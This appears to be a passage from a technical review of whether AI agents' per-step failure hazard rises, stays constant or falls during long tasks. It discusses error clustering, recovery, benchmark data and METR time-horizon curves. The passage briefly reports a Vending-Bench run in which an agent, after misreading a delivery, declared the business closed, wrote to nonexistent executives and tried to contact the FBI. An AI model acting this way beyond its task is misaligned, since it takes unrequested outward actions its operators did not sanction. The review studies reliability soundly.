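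An agent's context usually contains both kinds of error. A mistyped command from an hour ago resembles the wrong sums, and thinking may well make it harmless. Three failed attempts to fix a bug the agent is still working on are more like the incorrect drafts. If contextual drag carries over to agents, the hazard would rise most during repeated attempts to get past a single obstacle, and might fall once the agent succeeded.

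*Pigeonholing* (2026) also found that stronger models are vulnerable. Mistakes in the context reduced the performance of a group that included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. The models became more likely to repeat a mistake as the conversation got longer. In these experiments, nobody told the models they were wrong, whereas a coding agent usually sees an error message or a failed test.

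### Success that falls faster than exponentially

If the hazard rises with length, the success rate should fall faster than the half-life model predicts. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in tasks that repeat one simple operation. They asked GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of operators from quantum mechanics, though not every model did every task. The models had no tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every position in it was right.

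Success fell faster than exponentially in all 19 combinations of model and task. Short answers were almost always correct, and then accuracy collapsed around a certain length, which ranged from 7 to 344 positions. Hou and colleagues described the decline with the formula

S(N) = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added position. An α of 1 gives the exponential curve. Their estimates of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. These values look small, but their effect compounds. With β₀ at 0.1% and α at 1.01, a model gets 77% of 100-position problems right and 23% of 200-position problems. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length would have reduced 77% only to 59%.

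The exponential clearly fits the data poorly, but this formula is not the only alternative. Hou and colleagues also fitted a stretched exponential, or Weibull, curve, which fit best in 14 of the 19 cases. A decline faster than exponential corresponds to κ above 1, whereas Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model on METR's tasks. The tasks may explain the difference. In Hou and colleagues' problems, every step is much like the last, and the model must give the whole answer in one reply, without outside feedback that could reveal a mistake. METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty, and agents can run their code and correct it.

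Like METR's curves, these curves compare separate sets of problems and do not show where in an answer the errors occurred. They would look the same if models made more errors at every step of a long problem, including the first. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect later ones, but they describe the mechanism as an open question. It cannot be self-conditioning on wrong output, because the curves track only answers that contain no wrong output.

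Length itself did matter in a further test, in which Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the operator problems in two halves, with a separate prompt for each. The length at which the model succeeded half the time rose from about 80 positions to 136. Splitting the problems would have made no difference if the hazard were constant.

### Measuring the hazard step by step

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the hazard directly within runs. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a short code, add two numbers, and report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. The context contained the model's own earlier answers, including any mistakes. Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs.

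The hazard was different for each part:

- The running count had no errors in 8,000 steps.
- Errors in copying the code and adding the numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step throughout, although the data could not rule out a moderate increase.
- The hazard for recognizing duplicates rose about sixfold, from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% after that. A second set of runs on another machine gave almost the same result.

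A single hazard for the whole task would have hidden these differences. The later steps were also harder because the model had many more codes to remember, so the increase for duplicates does not mean that it became worse at the same job. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it about as often late in the run as early on. The additional errors came from codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and from new codes that it wrongly reported as duplicates. It made 1 such false report in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 in 3,740 after it.

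Serval also checked whether self-conditioning could explain the increase, by counting only steps with no earlier error in the run. The hazard still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Though based on very few errors, this suggests that the hazard can rise even without earlier mistakes. Larger models did better, as they did with long contexts in the running-sum experiment. Late in the run, the 14-billion-parameter model had about an eighth of the 8-billion model's hazard, and the 32-billion model about a twenty-eighth.

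The running count was reliable only while the context stayed simple. When Serval added a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. An agent's context is full of such text, including logs, web pages and file listings. In another test, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count came before each new record, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

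Carrying a wrong number forward is different from self-conditioning. The original error makes every later answer wrong, but the model still adds one correctly at each step, so it makes no further mistakes as measured by turn accuracy. An agent can therefore ruin a whole run without becoming more likely to make a new error.

### Evidence from agents and newer models

Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in more realistic settings, using failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They counted failures in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged its progress because of them. These made up roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld, where agents do household chores in a text-based simulation, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online store, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording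 its search and paging through irrelevant results.

This is weak evidence for self-conditioning, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions will repeat the same mistake whether or not it can see the earlier ones. The sample contained only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents recovered from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective, which is why they relied on an artificial task for their main result.

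Other studies of long tasks point to errors that persist. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on data analysis over many turns. The most common errors specific to long tasks were what it calls cascade errors, in which the current turn is correct in itself but builds on a wrong result from an earlier turn. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Deleting the failed call from the context made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the call.

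Long runs of dependent steps do not always break down. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carried out MD5, an algorithm that turns data into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents this result as evidence against pessimism about self-conditioning and long contexts. The tools matter because software that does the arithmetic exactly removes one source of error in the running-sum task.

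Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that researchers have demonstrated self-conditioning only with rewritten histories and no environment for the model to act on. They tested newer models on a task in which an agent looks up values and saves them in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. They stopped 319 runs two-thirds of the way through, after the agent had saved a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They measured the share of the next few unfinished entries that were right at the end.

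The models got 50% of these entries right when the history was left unchanged. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. The share fell to 44% when Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid.

If these models went wrong mainly because they saw an error, hiding it should have helped. But in 272 of the 319 runs, the wrong entry itself counted towards the score, and the rewritten history gave the models no reason to correct it. Pakhomov and colleagues did not include runs without an error, so their experiment does not show how much one error raises the chance of another in these newer models.

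## Whether clustered errors in real agent runs mean a rising hazard

If an agent's first error always ends its run, self-conditioning cannot raise the hazard of failure, because every run still going has no earlier errors. The same holds if the first error makes success impossible but the agent keeps working without knowing it, because the run has already failed before any later errors occur. Self-conditioning affects the failure hazard only when agents make errors they could still recover from.

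Researchers have now labelled thousands of real runs step by step, and the errors cluster. Whether this means a rising hazard depends on how long an error's effects last and on which runs are compared.

### Errors a run can survive

The three-state model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how survivable errors affect the hazard. A run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has probability q of becoming contaminated by an error. A contaminated run has probability b of failing permanently and probability r of becoming clean again because the agent repairs the error. Otherwise it stays contaminated.

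Only contaminated runs can fail at the next step, so the hazard is b times the share of surviving runs that are contaminated:

h = b · x / (c + x)

where c and x are the shares of all runs that are clean and contaminated. Every run starts clean, so the hazard starts at zero. The table shows how it develops with q at 3% and b at 5%, values that Wang and colleagues chose for illustration.

| Steps completed | Hazard with no repairs (r = 0) | Hazard with frequent repairs (r = 30%) |
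|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 0.36% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.40% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 0.40% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 0.40% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 0.40% |

Without repairs, the hazard climbs towards 3% per step, and half the runs have failed by step 44. With frequent repairs, it levels off near 0.4% per step, and half the runs have failed by about step 176.

The chances q, b and r never change. The hazard rises only because a growing share of the surviving runs carry an error, as in the earlier example of errors that do not end a run at once. That share eventually reaches 60% without repairs and 8% with them. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the hazard averaged over all surviving runs from the hazard of a particular run given its history.

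Repairs also determine how long the hazard rises. An agent that repairs errors quickly reaches its final hazard within about ten steps, so over a run of several hundred steps it would be hard to tell from an agent with a constant hazard. If an agent never repairs errors, its hazard rises for much longer. In the three-state model, frequent repairs therefore produce an apparently constant hazard, whereas Ord inferred from such a hazard that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

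The hazard would keep rising only if something else changed during the run. For example, each further error might make failure more likely or make existing errors harder to repair. Self-conditioning could have either effect, but so could the ordinary consequences of an error, such as a growing number of files that depend on a faulty one.

### How often one error follows another

The largest set of step-by-step labels comes from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs and released some of them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Agents fixed problems in real software projects in 565 runs, carried out tasks in a computer terminal (termed "computer use" in the paper) in 1,851, and analysed biological data in 102. The coding and terminal agents used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Runs averaged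 about 30 steps in coding and terminal tasks and 10 in biology, and the longest had 200.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed well, though not perfectly, on whether a run contained a mistake and on where the first one was. For the coding and terminal runs, Rahman and colleagues also checked existing labels for all the other steps. A step counted as an error if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution.

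Errors were 11 to 14 times as common after a wrong step as after a correct one.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of an error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Level at which these two rates would hold the average | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of all labelled steps that were wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The third row assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. Let a be the error rate after a correct step, and d the difference between the two rates. If pₜ is the average error rate at step t, then

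pₜ₊₁ = a + d · pₜ

which settles at a / (1 − d). In software engineering a is 3.0% and d is 37.4 percentage points, so the average rises from 3.0% at the first step to 4.8% by the fifth. In computer use it rises from 5.3% to 11.2% by the eighth. After that it stays flat however long the run lasts.

Errors can therefore cluster strongly even if the error rate stops growing after a few steps. A cluster usually ends quickly, after an average of 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use, and new clusters begin at a steady rate. In the previous section's formula for accumulating errors, the error rate keeps growing because every earlier error keeps adding to it and the agent never repairs any.

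The close match between the last two rows of the table does not show that the real error rate was flat, because rates pooled over all steps would roughly reproduce the overall share of errors even if errors had become steadily more common. A better test would compare steps that follow a correct step but differ in how many older errors came before. Similar error rates across those steps would suggest that only the latest step matters. The ratio that Rahman and colleagues report does not make this comparison, since it uses only the preceding step.

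### Clusters without any influence between steps

Errors can cluster even if no error causes the next. Suppose 8% of runs have a 50% chance of error at each step and the other 92% have a 1% chance, independently of the run's earlier steps. A wrong step usually comes from one of the error-prone runs, so the next step is wrong 41% of the time, compared with only 3.1% after a correct step. These figures are almost the same as those for software engineering, although the chance of an error never changes within a run.

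Real runs probably don't divide so neatly, but they do differ in difficulty and in the model used. Wang and colleagues raise this problem about several results that seem to show errors causing more errors. When GPT-4 edited code through SWE-agent, software that lets a model work on a code repository, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the model, or the edit may have been hard to begin with.

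Wang and colleagues also cite research on predicting which runs will fail. The predictors' published accuracy was based almost entirely on comparisons between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, they did little better than chance at distinguishing between runs of the same task.

Annotators can also create clusters by the way they count errors. An agent that adopts a wrong assumption and then takes four steps based on it may receive five error labels for one mistake. Turn accuracy, which Sinha and colleagues used for the running sum, avoids this problem. TRAVERSE has no equivalent measure for every step, so its 40.4% includes both old errors carried forward and new ones.

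### Fresh errors and recovery

Rahman and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the failed runs and classify each human-marked error as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier error. Fresh errors made up 58% of errors in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. Labels from a second model showed a similar decline, though the two models often classified individual errors differently.

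Fresh errors need not have become rarer as their share fell, because failed runs had more errors in total in each successive third. If the last third contained about 1.5 times as many errors as the first, both had the same number of fresh errors, and the whole increase came from the consequences of earlier errors.

Restricting this analysis to failed runs also over-represents late errors. An agent that makes an error early has more time to recover than one that makes the same error just before the end, and if it recovers, the analysis excludes its run. Errors in failed runs would therefore be concentrated towards the end even if agents made them at a constant rate.

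The position of the first mistake gives another rough check on whether the error rate is constant. In runs of typical length, constant error rates of 3.0% and 5.3% would put the median first mistake at around step 10 in both domains. Among the failed runs in TRAVERSE, the median was later in software engineering (step 14) and earlier in computer use (step 7). The software engineering median may be later partly because agents often begin by reading code, and a step that only reads something cannot count as an error.

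Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs where they had made a first mistake. They therefore recover from errors often enough for self-conditioning to matter. The recovery rate differed widely between domains, at 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use.

Agents in software engineering recovered more often even though their reasoning failed to mention the error in 76% of cases, whereas agents in computer use usually noticed theirs. Within each domain, noticing a mistake changed the recovery rate by at most two points. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to the environment. A failing test shows a coding agent that its work is wrong, and a passing one confirms the repair, while many terminal tasks provide no such check.

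The three-state model gives an idea of how much this difference could matter. With q at 3%, b at 5%, and r set so that an agent repairs 72% of its errors before they become fatal, the hazard levels off at about 0.7% per step. If r is lowered so that the agent repairs only 19%, the hazard levels off at 2.1% and takes much longer to get there. Two agents that make errors equally often can therefore have failure hazards that differ threefold, and only the agent that repairs fewer errors would show a prolonged rise.

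Step labels are a poor guide to whether an earlier error still affects a run. In about 84% of failed coding and terminal runs, the last step was correct in itself. An agent can follow a sound procedure for a long time after an error has made success impossible, so a low error rate late in a run does not mean a low chance of failure. In 43% of failed runs, the annotators could not trace the failure to a single decisive mistake.

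Other evidence that agents rarely repair their errors comes only from failed runs. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had seen or written something that contradicted the error before the run ended, but they seldom acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error.

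The sample excluded runs in which the agents fixed the fault and solved the task, which at least partly explains why it contains no successful repairs. The early faults are also compatible with a constant hazard. If each step of a 100-step run had a 3% chance of introducing the decisive fault, half of the runs with such a fault would have it by step 22.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Comparing runs by the same model on the same task removes differences in difficulty. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) makes this comparison with published runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use software such as Gmail, online shops and databases. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times, and a typical task took about 20 rounds of tool use.

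All three attempts failed for 65% of the model-task combinations, and all three succeeded for 12.5%. Lee focused on the 515 with mixed results. The instructions were the same each time, so he attributed the different outcomes to randomness in how the model chose its words and actions.

Lee defined each task's usual path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of its successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. He then measured how closely each run matched this set on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher than failed runs by the same model.

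A tool call was more than twice as likely to be off this path if the previous call was also off it, an increase of 22.7 percentage points. The effect was stronger in runs that eventually failed. Lee calls this self-reinforcing drift.

This evidence does not depend on mixing easy and hard tasks, so it supports influence between steps more strongly than the TRAVERSE ratio does. But it concerns departures from the usual path, which are not necessarily errors. An agent that chooses an uncommon but valid tool may need it several times in a row, which would produce some clustering even if the agent was not confused.

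Even if every departure were an error, the error rate would soon level off. With a difference of 22.7 points, the formula above gives a long-run rate 1.29 times the rate after a normal call. For an agent that leaves the path after 10% of its normal calls, about 13% of all calls would be departures over a long run.

Lee also found no statistically significant difference between successful and failed runs halfway through, a barely significant one at 75% of the run and a clear one at the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift and rules out a single early mistake as the usual cause of failure.

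But a late difference does not establish a rising hazard. If decisive errors were spread evenly over the run, about half of the runs that eventually fail would not yet have made one by the midpoint, so the gap would widen under a constant hazard too. Failure may also cause some of the gap. For instance, a run that stops before sending the final email never uses the email tool, so it matches the usual path less closely. Lee checked that run length did not explain the result, but this only partly addresses the concern.

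### Derailment in a simulated business

Much longer runs show how an agent can get stuck in a contaminated state. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Each decision was simple, but a run could last 2,000 messages and usually used about 25 million tokens. Each model completed five runs.

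The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, started with $500 and finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model went off course in some runs because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop, and it rarely recovered.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent believed an order had arrived before it had. Its attempts to stock the machine failed, and it concluded the business was collapsing. It wrote to executives who did not exist and declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. One misjudged delivery date led to dozens of further mistakes, each a fairly natural response to the one before.

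Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so an ever-growing context cannot explain a breakdown late in a run. The limit also removed old errors from view, unless the agent had recorded them in its notes or was still dealing with their effects.

This makes Vending-Bench good evidence that contamination can last. It is much weaker evidence about the hazard, since five runs per model are too few to show whether derailment becomes more likely with time. On average, sales stopped for good 82% of the way through Sonnet's runs and 13% of the way through those of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but many different hazard curves could produce these averages. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, has since released Vending-Bench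 2, which lasts a simulated year according to *AutoVend* (2026).

### Failures at the start of longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) make the most direct claim that errors accumulate in real runs. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two set-ups, which produced 23,392 runs in all.

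With the simpler set-up, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60% and then 51%, but was 52% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if every step had the same independent chance of failure. In one of their two examples, Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks were four times as long, a constant hazard would predict 0.758⁴, or 33%, but it succeeded at 22%. In the other, Mistral Nemo succeeded at 53.5% of short tasks. If medium tasks were twice as long, a constant hazard would predict 29%, but it succeeded at 12%.

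These examples are not representative. By the first calculation, eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts, some by a small margin and others by a large one. DeepSeek V3 succeeded at 85% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 74%.

The assumed ratio of four is also doubtful. A task in the third group takes a human at least six times as long as one in the first. A ratio of six lowers the prediction for Qwen3 30B to 19%, which is below its actual score.

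Human time did not reliably indicate how much work an agent had to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while coding tasks that take a person about as long needed 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for coding, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents. One would expect this if the risk of failure depended more on how many steps the agent took than on how long the task takes a person.

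Khanal and colleagues also examined runs that ended before the agent completed the first part of the task. These early failures rose from 1% of runs on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Khanal and colleagues describe this increase as a direct sign that one error makes the next more likely.

The finding suggests a different explanation, that longer tasks are harder from the outset. An agent working on the first part of a long task has not yet built up the history that later parts would add, so that history cannot explain why it fails more often at that stage. Errors might still accumulate within the first part, which may itself take many steps. Testing this would require comparing first parts of equal length and difficulty.

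Some runs may have ended early for reasons that had little to do with errors. The software stopped a run when it exceeded its token budget or repeated the same call three times within six steps. A long task with large files could use up the budget before the agent finished the first part.

The study's measure of "meltdown" is no better as evidence of accumulating errors. It flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within a few steps. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to the models' more ambitious strategies. The measure would also miss many of the loops that usually count as a breakdown, because an agent that calls the same tool over and over shows no variety.

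### Which runs are left at late steps

The average error rate can rise with step number even if no agent becomes less reliable, because the runs that reach step 50 are not a random sample of those that started. Suppose half the runs are easy, with errors at 1% of steps, and finish after 20 steps. The other half are hard, with errors at 5% of steps, and last for 60. The average error rate is 3% up to step 20 and 5% after that because only the hard runs remain, although the rate within each run stays constant.

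The bias can go in either direction. In TRAVERSE's biology runs, failed attempts averaged 11.7 steps and successful ones 7.3, so the late steps come disproportionately from failed runs. In software engineering, successful runs were longer, averaging 35.8 steps compared with 27.8 for failed ones. Late steps there come more often from successful runs, which would tend to hide an increase in errors.

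Dividing each run into thirds, as Rahman and colleagues did, avoids part of the problem because every run contributes to every third. But the last third covers steps 7 to 10 in a ten-step run and begins after step 130 in a 200-step run. The method therefore shows what happens as runs approach their end, rather than as the history gets longer.

Other signs of decline need the same care. In Vending-Bench, average tool use by the two best models fell over the simulated days. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the drop to runs that had already ended, so it is not necessarily a sign that agents gradually gave up. However, they also found long inactive periods within individual runs by one of the two models, o3-mini.

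Runs can also end for reasons outside the agent's control. Wang and colleagues searched 58 published runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, and found that the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that none of the agents had written. Counting these cutoffs as agent failures would add the filter's hazard to the agent's own.

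Anyone estimating a failure hazard from real runs has to decide how to treat runs that ended without failing. Wang and colleagues recommend treating successful completion as a competing outcome, because a run that has finished the task can no longer fail. Statisticians can treat a run as merely cut short only if the reason it stopped was unrelated to its risk of failure. A service outage may meet that condition, but early success does not, because easier tasks tend to finish sooner.

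Even a correct calculation would average over tasks of different difficulty. Separating that effect from a change in hazard within runs requires many attempts by the same model at the same task, with the time of each failure recorded. Toolathlon's three attempts per task are enough to compare a success with a failure, but far too few to draw a survival curve for any task.

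## Whether success rates by task length can show how hazard changes within a run

METR's records usually contain about eight attempts at each task, more than Toolathlon's, but they show only whether each run succeeded, and each task has only one length. To estimate a hazard from them, Ord and Hamilton (2026) compared success rates on short and long tasks and treated the decline as a survival curve. Hamilton took a κ below 1 to mean that agents get better as a task goes on, although he cautioned that task length and difficulty are almost inseparable in this data. But if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, κ can be below 1 even when an agent's hazard never changes during a run.

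### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a hazard of 0.5% per minute, and half are hard, with a hazard of 5% per minute. Both hazards stay constant from the beginning of a task to the end. The success rate at length t is then the average of two exponential curves:

S(t) = ½ exp(−0.005t) + ½ exp(−0.05t)

The last column of the table gives the hazard calculated from how steeply this average declines, if the average is mistaken for a single survival curve.

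| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.75% |
| 15 minutes | 93% | 47% | 70% | 2.0% |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 22% | 54% | 1.4% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 2 hours | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.5% |

The apparent hazard falls from 2.75% for very short tasks, which is the average of the two hazards, to about 0.8% at one hour, though no individual task's hazard falls. At one hour the agent rarely completes a hard task, so 94% of its successes come from easy tasks and the apparent hazard is close to the easy-task hazard. The 80% horizon in this example is about 9 minutes and the 50% horizon is about 36 minutes, which gives a κ of 0.81, close to the 0.82 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons.

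Demographers have known for decades that a group's death rate can fall while each person's own risk stays the same or rises. This happens because the frailest people tend to die first, leaving survivors who are increasingly robust. Survival analysts call these differences in individual risk frailty.

Ord warned of this effect in his 2025 footnote, but he did not discuss it in his 2026 post accepting that hazards decline.

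### How much tasks of the same length differ

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, mainly argued that several growth curves fit the past record of AI progress equally well but give very different forecasts. Moss compared the curves using item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Each task had its own difficulty as well as the time a human takes to complete it.

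Tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. A task two standard deviations harder was as hard as an average task about 23 times as long.

Differences this large could account for most of the apparent fall in the hazard. If every task had a constant hazard, and the hazards of equally long tasks followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the spread Moss estimated, the 80% horizon would be about 18% of the 50% horizon. That corresponds to a κ of about 0.67, close to the 0.6 that Ord reported for most models. This is a rough calculation because Moss fitted logistic curves instead of hazards, and the estimated spread includes errors in the recorded human times.

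Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length also affect what an 80% horizon means. Moss calls the horizon "typical" if it refers to a task of average difficulty for its length, and "marginal" if it refers to one picked at random. The two agree at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon is roughly a tenth as long, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute.

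Moss described METR's figure as a typical horizon. METR researchers replied in the comments that it was closer to marginal, because METR fits one curve to all the tasks at each length. Moss withdrew the description but doubted that the figure was truly marginal. According to one reply, when a model has no separate term for difficulty, differences between tasks affect the slope of its curve. METR's slope therefore reflects both how quickly success declines as a task gets longer and how much equally long tasks differ in difficulty, and the single-run curve does not separate the two.

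Repeated runs give more direct evidence of these differences. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often an agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human, this would happen for about 60% of agent-task pairs. In METR's data, it happened for 83%. Agents usually solve a given task almost every time or almost never, so a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks mostly reflects which of those tasks the agent can do.

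In Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model, each task has a difficulty shared by all agents, but they still had to allow for extra agreement between runs by the same agent. One ability score per agent and one difficulty score per task do not fully describe how an agent will do. Some tasks may suit one agent better than another that is equally capable overall.

Errors in the human times flatten the curve in the same way as differences in difficulty, because two tasks that both count as one-hour tasks may really take people 30 minutes and two hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks where METR relied on an estimate, the factor is four.

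These errors may also partly explain why different curves give different horizons. METR fitted four parametric curves, including a Weibull, to Claude Opus 4.6's results, and the 50% horizons ranged from about 8 to 12 hours. When METR corrected for noise in the human times, the range narrowed to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. METR stressed that the correction is very uncertain.

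The long end of the curve also depends on a few tasks. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from five research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. It succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Removing these tasks would also change the hazard an analyst calculated for the later part of a run, even though the runs were the same.

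In some fields, the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether an agent succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study that found a low correlation between the two for video-understanding tasks. The curve for such tasks would be nearly flat, with a κ close to zero, because human times carry little information about difficulty. Treating it as a survival curve would wrongly imply that almost all of an agent's risk of failure comes at the very start of a task.

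### What a horizon curve can rule out

Zhao worked out how much a horizon curve can reveal when tasks differ in difficulty. In Zhao's model, the chance of success at a task is

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

Here t is the human time, s sets the scale, and k is the within-run shape, which is the same for all tasks. Z is the task's difficulty factor, so a task with twice the Z of another has twice the hazard at every point. Z can have any distribution that is the same at every task length. METR's curve is the average of p over all tasks of length t.

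The simplest case shows how constant hazards can produce METR's curve exactly. Let each task have a constant hazard λ, and let λ vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/H. The average success rate is then

∫ exp(−λt) · H exp(−Hλ) dλ = H / (H + t) = 1 / (1 + t/H)

where the integral runs over all positive values of λ. This is METR's logistic curve with a slope β of 1 and a 50% horizon of H. Taken as a survival curve, it has a hazard of 1/(H + t), which falls steadily with length, although every task has a constant hazard. Zhao shows from established mathematical results that constant hazards can produce a logistic curve with any slope up to 1. The lower the slope, the more the tasks have to differ.

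A logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any within-run shape k of at least β. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty makes the curve shallower than the curves of the individual tasks, so a shallow curve can come from tasks with steeply rising hazards if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Averaging never makes the curve steeper, so k cannot be less than β.

For a Weibull curve, the same rule holds with κ in place of β. A κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard inside a run could be falling, constant or rising. Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard in every task, and the fitted κ was 0.53.

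Within Zhao's model, a slope above 1 would imply a rising hazard, but no slope could establish a falling one, however accurately METR measured it. Two published horizons are enough to check whether the slope of a logistic curve, β, is above 1, because β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its slope is almost exactly 1.

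### Comparing two runs at the same task

Zhao's remedy is to use the repeated runs. If runs at a task are independent, the chance that two of them both succeed is p², and

p² = exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

So two successes at a task of length t are exactly as likely as one success at an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Since this is true for every value of Z, it is also true of the average over all tasks. With S(t) as the single-run curve and S₂(t) as the chance that two runs at the same task both succeed,

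S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

The curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k on a base-2 logarithmic axis, where each unit is a doubling of human time. We can therefore calculate k from the size of the shift without knowing how difficulty varies.

With a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at one-hour tasks as once at two-hour tasks. The table applies the formula to three agents with the same single-run curve, which has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.8.

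| Within-run shape k | Hazard inside a run | One run succeeds at a one-hour task | Two runs both succeed | Length at which one run is equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 50% | 33% | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% | 2 hours |
| 2 | Rising | 50% | 43% | 1 hour 25 minutes |

If the agent had a 50% chance of solving each one-hour task, two independent runs on the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solved half the tasks and never solved the others, both runs would succeed on 50% of the tasks.

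When two runs of the same task nearly always have the same outcome, tasks must differ a great deal, which by itself would make the average curve very shallow. The actual average curve is steeper than that, so success at each task must decline steeply with length. More agreement between runs therefore points to a higher k.

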